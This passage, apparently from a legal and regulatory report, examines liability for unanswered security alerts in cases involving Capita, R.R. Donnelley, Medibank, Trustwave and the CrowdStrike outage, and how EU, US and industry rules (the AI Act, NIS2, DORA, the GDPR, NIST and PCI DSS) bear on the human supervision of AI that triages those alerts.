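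Two of the SEC's five commissioners disagreed. Peirce and Uyeda (2024), in *Hey, look, there's a hoof cleaner!*, compared the provision to a multi-tool to which the SEC kept adding attachments. They argued that Congress took the wording from a 1973 auditing standard about recording transactions correctly. In that standard, "assets" are things that a company exchanges, transfers or uses in its transactions, such as cash, and not the computer systems that process payments.

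Peirce and Uyeda contrasted the case with frauds described in a 2018 SEC report, in which criminals tricked finance staff into sending company money abroad. Those companies had lost control of their cash, whereas R.R. Donnelley found no evidence that the attackers had reached its financial systems. They also feared that the SEC could now call any security practice it disliked an accounting violation, and they thought it wrong to stretch a law to punish the victim of an attack.

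Their objection was about the SEC's powers. They did not argue that R.R. Donnelley had handled its alerts well or challenge the finding about informing managers.

Holland & Knight (2024) described the same dispute as "hotly contested" in the SolarWinds case. In July 2024, a month after the R.R. Donnelley order, the SolarWinds judge dismissed the SEC's claim under this provision, holding that it covers financial accounting and not cybersecurity. R.R. Donnelley had settled, so no court reviewed the SEC's reading in its case. The order therefore only weakly supports the idea that ignoring alerts breaks accounting law. It is more useful as an account of what a regulator considers poor supervision of a monitor, and another regulator could make the same criticisms under a law that plainly covers security.

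### Medibank: alerts in an email inbox

In August 2022 an attacker got into the network of Medibank, one of Australia's large private health insurers, with login details stolen from a contractor's employee. The stolen details were enough because Medibank's remote access system did not require a second proof of identity.

According to a court document from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), *Australian Information Commissioner v Medibank Private Limited* (2024), Medibank's endpoint detection software raised several alerts on about 24 and 25 August and sent them to an email address used by the security team. The commissioner alleges that neither Medibank nor its service provider properly triaged or escalated these alerts, or others that followed, and that the attacker copied about 520 gigabytes of data over the next seven weeks.

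Medibank's security team triaged a serious alert on 11 October. It called in an outside firm, whose analyst noticed on 16 October that suspicious amounts of data had left the network. iTnews' *Medibank allegedly missed EDR alerts before data breach* reports that Medibank had up to six weeks to act, but by the dates in the court document it had more than seven. In November and December, someone published stolen data on the dark web, including customers' diagnoses and treatment dates.

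The OAIC (2024) announced the case on 5 June 2024. It argues that Medibank failed to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information of 9.7 million people. Its list of reasonable steps includes four on the handling of alerts:

- Someone should have reviewed and triaged every alert from the endpoint software.
- Medibank should have had written rules for escalating any alert that the first reviewers did not dismiss.
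- It should have checked the first reviewers' work regularly, to catch alerts they had wrongly dismissed or escalated.
- It should have set up alerts for unusually large transfers of data from important servers.

This is more specific about how to supervise triage than anything in the Capita notice. An organisation that lets AI close alerts could claim to have taken the first step because its software examines every alert. The OAIC wrote of a "first-level review team", which suggests that it had people in mind, but it did not rule out software. The third step would be harder to avoid, because it requires someone to check the dismissals, whether a person or software made them. But the OAIC argues that Medibank should have taken either all of the steps on its list or some sufficient combination of them, so the court could rule against Medibank without deciding that any one of the four was essential.

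According to the OAIC, Medibank had 13 full-time security staff and budgeted A$1 million a year for cybersecurity, compared with revenue of about A$7.1 billion. Thirteen people could keep two on duty around the clock, with three or four left for other work. Medibank also had a service provider to help with alerts, but the public version of the court document omits the provider's name and does not specify who was supposed to monitor the inbox.

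It also does not give the number, wording or severity rating of the August alerts, all of which would affect how careless it was to miss them. The ICO emphasised that Capita's alert was written in plain English and mentioned stolen credentials. The FireEye alerts at Target had only a generic name, and Medibank's position would be stronger if its alerts were equally vague.

The maximum penalty is A$2.22 million for each contravention. The OAIC argues that Medibank committed a separate contravention for each of the 9.7 million people, which would put the theoretical maximum at about A$21.5 trillion. In the alternative, it argues for a single contravention covering everyone, which would cap the penalty at A$2.22 million. No court would impose anything close to the larger sum, but the number of contraventions the court finds could matter more to Medibank than its findings about the alerts.

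All of this comes from the regulator, the OAIC. Its published documents do not include Medibank's defence or any ruling, so the allegations about the alerts remain unproven.

### What each regulator had to prove

| | Capita | R.R. Donnelley | Medibank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Were the security measures appropriate to the risk? | Were the controls over access to assets and reports to managers adequate? | Did the insurer take reasonable steps, and was any failure serious or repeated? |
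| **Who decides** | The ICO, with a right of appeal | The SEC, in an agreed order | The Federal Court |
| **What the regulator says about cause** | A response within four hours would probably have prevented the theft | The attackers took data during the delay | Poor security exposed people to harm |
| **Result** | Breaches admitted, £14 million fine | No admission or denial, $2.125 million penalty | Allegations only |

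None of the three regulators had to show that a person would probably have stopped the attack, as a negligence claimant must. The ICO concluded that a faster response would probably have protected Capita's data, but it could have found a breach without that conclusion. The OAIC alleges that the failures at Medibank put people at risk, but does not set out what would have happened if someone had opened the inbox on 25 August.

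A regulator can therefore build its case from staffing rosters, response times and contracts, which are much easier to prove than what an intruder would have done next. Causation still affects the size of a penalty. The ICO considered Capita's breach more serious because of the number of people affected, and less serious because of the lack of significant actual harm.

These cases are a poor guide to the penalty for an unanswered alert alone, because each regulator also cited other failings. Multi-factor authentication would probably have kept the attacker out of Medibank whether or not anyone read the alerts. Capita's £14 million fine covers its weak internal barriers as well as its 58-hour response, and the ICO did not say how much of it was for the delay.

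## Trustwave and CrowdStrike: claims against security suppliers

The SEC penalised R.R. Donnelley partly for how it had supervised its outside monitor. A company in that position may want to recover some of its loss from the monitor or the maker of its detection software. Customers and insurers have tried this several times against Trustwave, a Chicago firm that scans networks for weaknesses, checks whether companies meet the card industry's security rules, and investigates break-ins. Their biggest obstacle has often been the customer's contract with Trustwave. Delta Air Lines faces a similar problem in its suit against CrowdStrike, whose endpoint detection software crashed millions of computers in July 2024.

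### Heartland: a $30 million loss and an $80,000 fee

In 2008 a hacker stole card numbers from the network of Heartland, a payment processor, and banks sued the company. Trustwave had scanned parts of that network, and in April 2008 it certified that Heartland met the card industry's rules. Two insurers paid Heartland $30 million and took over its right to sue (subrogation). In June 2018 they sued Trustwave in an Illinois court for professional malpractice, six days after Trustwave asked a Delaware court to rule that their demands came too late, according to Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach*.

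A 2007 contract made Trustwave liable only for gross negligence (extreme carelessness), capped its liability at the fees Heartland had paid, and excluded indirect losses. Heartland also acknowledged that Trustwave's services did not guarantee that its systems were secure. The insurers put the fees at about $80,000, so under the cap they could recover less than 0.3% of what they had paid out.

They argued that such a low cap was unenforceable. The Delaware judge disagreed in March 2024. He compared the contract with those for home inspections and fire alarms, where courts have upheld limits of a few hundred dollars against losses of hundreds of thousands. He reasoned that a security firm is not automatically its customer's insurer, since it would otherwise have to raise its prices dramatically or risk bankruptcy after a single mistake.

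How much fees would rise depends on how often suppliers make such mistakes. A supplier with 1,000 customers that had to pay out $30 million once a year would need an extra $30,000 from each, which would add 38% to an $80,000 fee. Some customers might prefer to pay that, but others would rather buy insurance, as Heartland did. Insurance also covers attacks that are no supplier's fault. However, a low liability cap gives a supplier less reason to spend money on preventing rare but very expensive mistakes.

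The case continued despite the cap. Another clause required Trustwave to cover claims against Heartland that resulted from Trustwave breaking its express promises. The contract did not make clear which clause took precedence, so the judge left that question for trial. He also rejected Trustwave's argument that the acknowledgement about security was a complete defence, because Trustwave had promised to work in a "professional and workmanlike manner".

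A missed attack therefore does not automatically breach a contract like this one, but careless work can. A supplier whose triage software misses 3% of attacks could point out that it never promised perfection. That argument would be less convincing if the supplier had replaced its product's AI model without retesting the product.

Heartland's conduct also gave Trustwave a defence. Heartland had discovered malicious software on its network within two days in December 2007 but did not remove all of it. It then told Trustwave that it had found a weakness, but not that someone had exploited it. Trustwave argued that Heartland had broken its promise to report any "suspected breach". The insurers replied that a breach occurs only when data leaves the network. The judge left this question for trial as well. A security supplier could raise the same defence against a customer that had ignored its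 own alerts or withheld them from the supplier.

The delay hurt the insurers too. In 2019 the court had dismissed their other claims, including gross negligence, because they had waited too long. By the time they demanded payment in 2018, Trustwave had thrown away its working papers from the 2008 assessment.

### Affinity Gaming: a break-in declared over

Affinity Gaming, which ran eleven casinos, learned in October 2013 that criminals were using its customers' card details. It hired Trustwave a week later to find the cause and help fix it. In January 2014 Trustwave reported that the "compromise has been contained", according to JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' articles. In April another firm tested Affinity's systems and noticed suspicious activity. Affinity then hired Mandiant, which found that the attackers still had a way in.

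Affinity alleged in its complaint, quoted by SecurityWeek, that Trustwave had suspected there was a back door but concluded that it was "inert". If so, the mistake resembles wrongly dismissing an alert, because Trustwave had noticed the evidence and dismissed it. Trustwave replied that it had agreed to examine only certain parts of the network that handled card data, according to an article reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange.

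Affinity Gaming sued Trustwave in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada in 2015. In September 2016, Judge Gloria Navarro ruled on Trustwave's request to dismiss the case. The table lists the main results from *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | Affinity alleged that Trustwave had promised to find and contain the cause, and had not |
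| Fraud, including fraud to win the contract | Proceeds | Affinity identified specific statements that it says were false |
| Deceptive trade practices | Proceeds for now | The claim works only if Nevada law applies |
| Gross negligence | Dismissed | Affinity alleged no duty separate from the contract |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Dismissed | Affinity did not allege that the statements were meant to guide others in business |

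The ruling on gross negligence reflects a general rule that breaking a contract is not by itself a tort, a type of civil wrong that includes negligence. A surgeon owes patients reasonable care whatever their contract says, but Trustwave had no duty to investigate Affinity's network until Affinity hired it. Without this rule, a customer could agree to a cap on damages in return for a lower price and then avoid the cap by suing for negligence. Navarro applied the rule under Delaware law, which the parties had chosen in their contract. She found the claim also failed under Nevada law because Affinity had not alleged that its injury was foreseeable.

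The rule makes the most sense when both sides understand what they are buying. A casino company can't easily judge whether an investigation is thorough. Navarro took account of that imbalance elsewhere, letting Affinity pursue a claim for a form of fraud that depends on a special relationship of trust. Affinity had alleged that Trustwave's expertise put it in a superior position.

Proving fraud could also free a customer from a contract's terms. If Trustwave had lied to win the contract, Affinity could cancel it, which might also void the choice of Delaware law and would probably remove any cap on damages. But Affinity would have to prove that Trustwave made a false statement knowingly or with reckless indifference to the truth. Poor software performance would not be enough, but a supplier that advertised a miss rate it had never measured would be at risk of such a claim.

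Mealey's (2016) reports that Navarro let Affinity amend its negligence claims, and that Affinity filed an amended complaint on 21 October 2016 that again alleged negligence. It is unclear how the case ended. The 2016 order did not decide whether Trustwave's investigation was careless.

### Suing someone else's supplier

The banks that briefly sued Trustwave over the Target breach faced a different difficulty because they were not its customers. Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank claimed at least $5 million in March 2014. They alleged that Trustwave had monitored Target and had told the retailer two months before the breach that it complied with the card industry's standards, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*.

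Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, answered in a letter that his company "did not monitor Target's network". SC Magazine's *Trustwave responds to Target breach lawsuit, bank drops out* reports that Trustmark had withdrawn the day before. Green Bank followed on 31 March, according to American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target*. Neither bank gave a reason, so the withdrawals don't prove that McCullen was right. A bank outside the contract usually can't know who was supposed to be watching the alerts, and may have to sue to find out.

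Insurers are better placed to sue because they inherit the customer's contract. Another insurer sued Trustwave over a breach at the card processor Euronet, and a Delaware court dismissed some of the claims but let others proceed (JD Supra). In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court revived insurers' claims against Blackbaud, a company that stores data for charities and schools, over a 2020 ransomware attack. The insurers had paid 97 policyholders (Romero, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court revives insurer claims in Blackbaud ransomware case*), and the ruling allows them to seek these losses collectively (Gross, 2026, *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*).

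The ruling could matter to companies that sell intrusion detection, although Blackbaud does not. Many customers lose too little to justify a lawsuit, but an insurer that covers dozens of them can combine the claims. Any liability cap in the customers' contracts would still bind the insurers, and suppliers may respond by lowering those caps.

### The update that crashed Windows

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an automatic update to its Falcon security software that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. The update itself caused the harm; no attacker was involved, and no alert went unanswered. The case still shows what can happen when security software acts on millions of machines before anyone has checked what it will do.

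CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules so that it can recognise new attack methods without a new version of the program. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. This caused no trouble as long as the last field contained a wildcard, because a wildcard matches anything and Falcon did not need to look up a value. One of the rules sent out on 19 July required a specific value in that field. Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value, and the whole computer crashed because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows.

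CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes several checks that could have caught the fault.

| Check | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|
| Building the program | Nothing compared the number of fields in the rule type with the number of values supplied |
| Automated tests | The test rules all had a wildcard in the last field |
| Stress test | It used a test rule that matched any value |
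| Validator, which checks new rules | It assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values |
| Safety check while Falcon runs | Falcon did not check the length of the list before reading from it |
| Staged release | CrowdStrike had no staged release for these rules |

In a preliminary report, CrowdStrike said it had relied on the original tests, the validator, and the success of earlier releases. It had released four rules of this type in March and April without trouble. But those rules had never used the faulty field, so their success was no evidence that it worked.

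A staged release would almost certainly have limited the damage, because computers crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon the relevant kind of notification. But starting with 1% of the affected machines would still have crashed about 80,000 computers. Running the update on a few of CrowdStrike's own computers first would probably have exposed the fault without harming any customer.

For this kind of error, human review is much less reliable than an automatic test on a real machine. A reviewer would have seen a rule with 21 entries for a type defined as having 21 fields, which looked correct. Finding the mistake would have required comparing the definition with the program's code. CrowdStrike's staff had chosen the test data by hand, and their choice of a wildcard helped to hide the fault.

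The same problem could affect software that isolates computers automatically. A mistaken decision about one laptop is a nuisance, but a faulty rule sent to every customer could disconnect all their laptops at once. Suppliers can reduce this risk by testing new rules on a few machines first and by limiting how many machines the software may isolate without a person's approval. With both precautions in place, the software can still isolate a single infected laptop within seconds.

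CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. That gives customers more protection against a bad update but also more responsibility. If an organisation delays its updates for a week and suffers an attack that the new rules would have detected, the supplier can cite the delay in its defence.

### Delta's claim

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights after the outage. According to the Australian radio station 2LT, Delta says the disruption cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses but saved it $50 million on fuel. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia three months after the outage. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue "much of its lawsuit", according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

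Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* gives the opposite impression, reporting that Ellerbe dismissed serious allegations, including product liability and deceptive business practices, but kept the gross negligence and computer trespass claims. It adds that a Georgia court can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain the claim could not succeed.

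The gross negligence claim matters because a contract's limit on damages may not protect a supplier that was extremely careless. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told reporters he expected the court either to find Delta's case weak or to cap the damages at a few million dollars. An award of $5 million would be 1% of Delta's net loss.

Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update "without minimal testing" and without staged deployment, as quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. According to Stempel, Ellerbe noted Delta's argument that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's technical analysis supports that argument, but it also describes several rounds of testing before the first rules were released and a validator that checked the July rules.

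Much may therefore depend on whether the court looks at CrowdStrike's care over the whole product or over this update. In the Affinity case, Navarro described gross negligence under Nevada law as a failure to use "even the slightest degree of care". Under a test that strict, CrowdStrike could probably defend itself if its earlier checks count. Delta's case is stronger if the court asks what CrowdStrike did to make sure these rules would run safely on a customer's computer.

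Delta also says CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent. This alleged interference with its computers makes the dispute look less like an ordinary breach of contract. Affinity's gross negligence claim failed partly because Affinity could not identify a duty outside its contract.

If Delta proves that CrowdStrike was at fault, it will still have to show how much of its loss CrowdStrike caused. Other airlines recovered faster, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's delay on its outdated systems and its refusal of their help. The faulty update may have caused the first day's cancellations, and Delta's choices may have prolonged the disruption. An organisation that responded slowly after its supplier missed an intruder would face the same argument.

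Meanwhile, Delta's passengers are suing the airline. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a federal judge let them pursue some previously failed claims in January 2026. Delta could therefore have to compensate its customers even if its contract prevents it from recovering most of the money from CrowdStrike. No court appears to have decided yet whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

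### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. It makes manufacturers liable for certain harm caused by a defective product, even if they were not negligent. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

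Only individuals can claim for their own losses under the directive, so it would not help a company in Delta's position. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. If a patient were injured because a faulty update shut down a hospital's computers, the patient might have a claim against the software's maker, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its lost income. Patients could not claim under the directive merely because a thief had copied their records, although they might have a claim under data protection law.

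For the people it covers, the directive removes some of the obstacles that customers faced in the American cases. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. It remains responsible for defects in updates it controls, and it can't reduce its liability to the injured person just because a hacker also contributed to the harm. Courts can order it to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the causal link is likely.

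A claim over a missed intrusion would still be difficult, because a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An update that crashes every computer it reaches clearly fails that test, but detection software that misses one attack may pass it, since no such software catches everything. A claimant would have a better case if the software had missed a well-known attack that similar products detect.

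The directive also does not cover services as such. A person injured because an outside monitor's analyst wrongly dismissed an alert would have to rely on other law. If AI software bought by the operating organisation had closed the same alert, that person might be able to sue the software's maker under the directive.

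## What laws and standards require of those who supervise security AI

The EU's product liability directive makes suppliers liable for certain harm. Other laws and standards set out how organisations should monitor their networks, and a few cover the supervision of AI. The most detailed rules on human oversight are in the EU's AI Act, but they probably do not apply to most intrusion detection. The duties that do apply come mainly from security and data protection law, which hardly mentions AI.

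### The AI Act's oversight duties

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides those duties between the provider, roughly the supplier, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An outside monitoring firm that uses AI to triage its customers' alerts would normally be a deployer too.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text as of July 2026, requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

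None of this requires a person to approve each decision. For AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the drafters did require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. Because they wrote that check for one use, a court is unlikely to require it for others.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system as the supplier instructs, suspend it if it seems to present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The article leaves the organisation free to arrange its own resources, so a regulator could object that one analyst supervising 5,000 decisions a day lacks support, but could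 not cite a required number of analysts.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. They also examine how hard it would be to enforce a duty to be aware of the bias. Bono's phishing experiment suggests that awareness would achieve little. His analysts knew roughly how often the AI was wrong, and many still accepted its false verdicts.

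These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the duties largely because the technical standards were late, and they left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

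A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppliers of security AI update their products constantly, so few could rely on this exemption for long. Replacing the language model in a triage agent might well count as a significant change, given how much the choice of model affected the number of missed attacks in tests by Tsegai and colleagues.

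### Why those duties mostly exclude intrusion detection

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. The closest to intrusion detection is AI that serves as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But Recital 55, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, excludes components intended to be used "solely for cybersecurity purposes" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

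A recital helps courts to interpret a law but does not have the force of an article. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, rely on this recital. The draft lists software that helps to detect unauthorised access as an example of AI that is not high-risk. It also excludes from the high-risk category components designed only to prevent damage caused by third parties, a description that fits most defences against intruders.

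The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from its draft guidelines, lists an AI system that monitors an electricity grid's network traffic and alerts security staff to possible intrusions as not high-risk. The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, but Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

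Under the Commission's examples, AI that watches the cameras around a power station is high-risk because it directly protects the physical site, but AI that watches the station's network is not, even though an intruder who gets in through the network may also be able to cut off the electricity. This distinction follows the Act's origins in product safety law, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a missed intruder could do.

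Security software that also has another function may still be covered. Suppose a water company's AI looks for intruders and also stops a pump when the pressure becomes dangerous. The exclusion would not apply because the company does not use the AI solely for cybersecurity. The system would then be high-risk if the government had formally identified the company as a critical entity.

Detection software that can disconnect equipment is harder to classify. A paragraph added by the 2026 amendment makes an AI system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Neither that paragraph nor the new list of exclusions mentions cybersecurity. If disconnecting equipment by mistake could leave a town without water, a regulator could argue that the software's failure endangers people, regardless of why the company bought it. The supplier would cite Recital 55 and the draft guidelines,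 and would probably win under the guidelines as they stand. But the Commission published that draft in May, before lawmakers adopted the new paragraph in July.

Employment rules might also cover intrusion detection. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* warns that AI which monitors workers' performance or behaviour is likely to be high-risk. Anomaly detection often builds a baseline of each employee's habits, but if its purpose is to spot stolen accounts and not to evaluate employees, the employment rules should not apply. An employer that also used the same baselines to judge its staff would find that much harder to argue.

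A third possibility, that AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices count as high-risk, has probably become less important. The Commission had earlier treated them as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*. Under the 2026 amendment, a product does not count as high-risk merely because it needs an outside assessment for risks unrelated to health and safety, which should exclude many of these devices.

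One duty in the AI Act does apply to ordinary security teams. Article 4 covers every AI system, whatever its risk, and requires suppliers and users to take measures to support the "AI literacy" of the staff who operate it. The article originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but lawmakers weakened it in July 2026, and now nobody has to guarantee any particular level. An organisation that gave its analysts no training on their triage software would be in breach, but a short course might be enough to comply.

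### Network monitoring under NIS2

The EU's main security law, NIS2, covers "essential" and "important" entities in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. It is a directive, so each EU country writes it into national law. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds detailed requirements for some digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and outside security-monitoring firms, but not for hospitals or electricity companies.

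The regulation requires organisations to automate monitoring "to the extent feasible" and to carry it out in a way that "minimises false positives and false negatives". An organisation usually cannot minimise both. Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20 attacks and raises 500 false alarms at one setting, but catches 19 and raises 1,500 at a more sensitive setting. The regulation does not specify which setting to choose.

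Managers, or other people with the authority to manage risks, must take responsibility for accepting any risk that remains after the organisation has taken its precautions, and the organisation must record why they accepted it. Engineers create such a risk when they set a triage classifier to discard up to 2% of real attacks unread. The regulation does not mention triage classifiers, but on a natural reading an engineer should not make this decision alone.

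Despite the preference for automation, the organisation must assign detection and response to "competent employees", assess suspicious events to decide whether they are incidents, and reassess them when new information arrives. Software that closed alerts with no way to reopen them would be difficult to reconcile with the duty to reassess.

When an alarm goes off, the organisation must ensure that "a qualified and appropriate response is initiated in a timely manner". Many of the other requirements apply only "where appropriate", but this one has no such exception. An organisation would struggle to comply if its software recorded thousands of warnings a day and notified nobody, as the credit union's did in *Studco*. The word "qualified" suggests a person, but the regulation does not define it, and a supplier could argue that an AI agent that investigates the alarm provides a qualified response.

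The regulation also covers sensors that stop working without anyone noticing, as Equifax's did when its certificate expired. Organisations must keep a list of the equipment whose activity they log and check, independently of the systems they monitor, that the monitoring systems are running.

If a requirement allows an organisation to decide that it is inappropriate or not feasible, the organisation must document its reasons. Obligations also depend on size and exposure to risk, so a small data centre can do less than a large cloud provider, but it may have to produce a written explanation after an intrusion.

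For outside monitors, the regulation's monitoring rules cover only activity on "their network and information systems", meaning the monitor's own. If the monitor ignores an alert from a customer's network, the customer will usually have to rely on the contract. Customers that are also covered by the regulation must decide what to put in that contract, including, where appropriate, the skills of the monitor's staff and a right to audit its work. They must also regularly check reports on whether the monitor is meeting its agreed service levels. The SEC faulted R.R. Donnelley for a similar failure to supervise its monitor.

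### What NIS2 expects of managers

Article 20 of NIS2 requires an organisation's senior managers to approve its security measures and oversee their implementation, and they "can be held liable" if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures (European Union, *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*). They must also take training so that they know enough to identify and assess security risks (DLA Piper, 2025).

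This does not require directors to read alerts, but they could not meaningfully oversee the software without some idea of how many alerts nobody reads and how many attacks it may miss. As in the Capita case, managers would gain little by claiming that nobody had told them.

National law determines how a director becomes liable. The organisation pays any fines. According to Absolute Security, a Dutch supplier, the law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, whichever is higher, and €7 million or 1.5% for important ones. For an essential entity with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be at least €40 million. As a last resort, the authorities can also seek to bar an essential entity's chief executive temporarily from holding a management role there.

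### Financial firms under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 10 requires them to detect unusual activity promptly, test their detection systems regularly, set thresholds for alerts, and have automatic mechanisms to alert the staff who respond to incidents. A bank whose software detected an attack but paged nobody, as happened at Hugging Face, would probably have to explain to regulators how it had met the last of these requirements.

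Article 10 also requires "sufficient resources and capabilities" to monitor users' activity and possible attacks. A technical standard from the European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), requires firms to rank alerts so that they can deal with incidents within the expected time "both during and outside working hours". A team that looks at Saturday's alerts on Monday would fail this requirement unless its expected time were two days or more.

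Each firm sets that expected time itself. But a supervisor could ask whether a generous target met the duty to detect attacks promptly, and could compare it with other firms' targets, as the ICO did with Capita.

DORA makes a financial firm's management ultimately responsible for its technology risks. A firm that hires an outside monitor remains fully responsible for complying. National authorities set and impose the penalties, and DORA does not set a maximum fine for financial firms.

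### Personal data and the burden of proof

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more organisations than NIS2 or DORA, because it applies to almost anyone who handles personal data. Article 32 requires security measures "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and, where appropriate, regular testing of whether those measures work. The ICO applied the British version of this law when it fined Capita for responding slowly to an alert, although Article 32 does not mention alerts.

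Because the law refers to the state of the art, the standard it sets can rise without an amendment. If reliable AI triage became cheap and common, an organisation that still left most of its alerts unread would find its arrangements harder to defend. An organisation that already used AI might be expected to check a sample of its closed alerts once that became normal practice.

The GDPR also helps people who sue after a breach. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on claims against Bulgaria's tax agency, brought after hackers stole millions of people's data from it. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the organisation controlling the data must prove its measures were appropriate. In an American negligence case, the claimant would have to prove that the security was inadequate.

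This difference matters when AI closed the alert, because the organisation has the logs, settings and test results, and the claimant usually has none of them. Claimants must still show that the breach of the GDPR caused them damage, although the court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 32. The maximum doubles if they also find a breach of the GDPR's basic principle that personal data must be secure.

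### American frameworks and New York's rules

The United States has no general equivalent of NIS2. Many organisations instead follow NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2024), which lists results that a good security programme should achieve. A 2017 executive order requires federal agencies to use the framework, which is voluntary for most private companies.

Under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, organisations should, among other things, monitor their networks for possible attacks, analyse suspicious events, pass information about them to authorised staff and tools, and devote adequate resources to security. NIST's accompanying examples suggest regular manual reviews of logs from technologies that automation cannot monitor well enough. This suggestion uses human review to fill gaps in automated monitoring and would not oblige anyone to check the alerts that software closes.

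NIST's incident-response guide, revised in April 2025, organises its recommendations around the same framework. The 2012 edition explained at length how to handle an incident. NIST dropped most of that material because the details now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed document to cover them. This is a fair reason for leaving out staffing levels and response times, but the omission makes the guide less useful to someone trying to prove that a response was too slow.

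In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and attacks that use AI. The part on defence is relevant to AI triage, but like the framework, it describes results and leaves organisations to decide how to achieve them.

Binding rules from New York's Department of Financial Services require the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to monitor users' activity and detect unauthorised access. Since May 2025, the largest firms have also had to use endpoint detection and a central system for logs and alerts. A firm's security chief can approve an alternative in writing if it is at least reasonably equivalent.

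The rules also require a firm to have enough qualified security staff to manage its risks and to carry out or oversee its main security work. The firm can use an outside company's staff but remains responsible for compliance. Its board, or an equivalent body, must confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources. Each year the chief executive and the security chief must either certify that the firm materially complied or admit that it did not and describe the failings.

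If a firm's records showed after an intrusion that nobody had read its endpoint alerts for months, the department could pursue the firm both for poor monitoring and for a false annual certificate. A material failure to comply for any 24-hour period violates the rules, so the department does not have to wait for a breach or prove that the failure caused one.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the card industry's standard

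ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how organisations should manage their use of AI. Organisations that follow it must assign responsibility for AI systems, assess the risks and monitor the systems in operation. The standard covers all kinds of AI, so it contains nothing specific about triaging alerts. Organisations can pay an independent body to certify that they follow it. A certificate would show that an organisation had a process for supervising its AI, but the organisation could still have too few analysts to read its most serious alerts.

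The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is much more specific. Businesses that handle card payments usually have to follow it under their contracts with banks and card networks. It requires them to review security logs at least once a day and to have designated staff available at all hours to respond to incidents. Their incident response plans must cover alerts from intrusion detection systems. They must also keep a year of logs, with the most recent three months ready for immediate analysis.

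Since March 2025, however, the standard has required businesses to use automated tools to review logs. The clearest rule on how often to review logs therefore applies mainly to software. The staff who must be available at all hours can be on call at home, so a small retailer does not need anyone watching a screen overnight.

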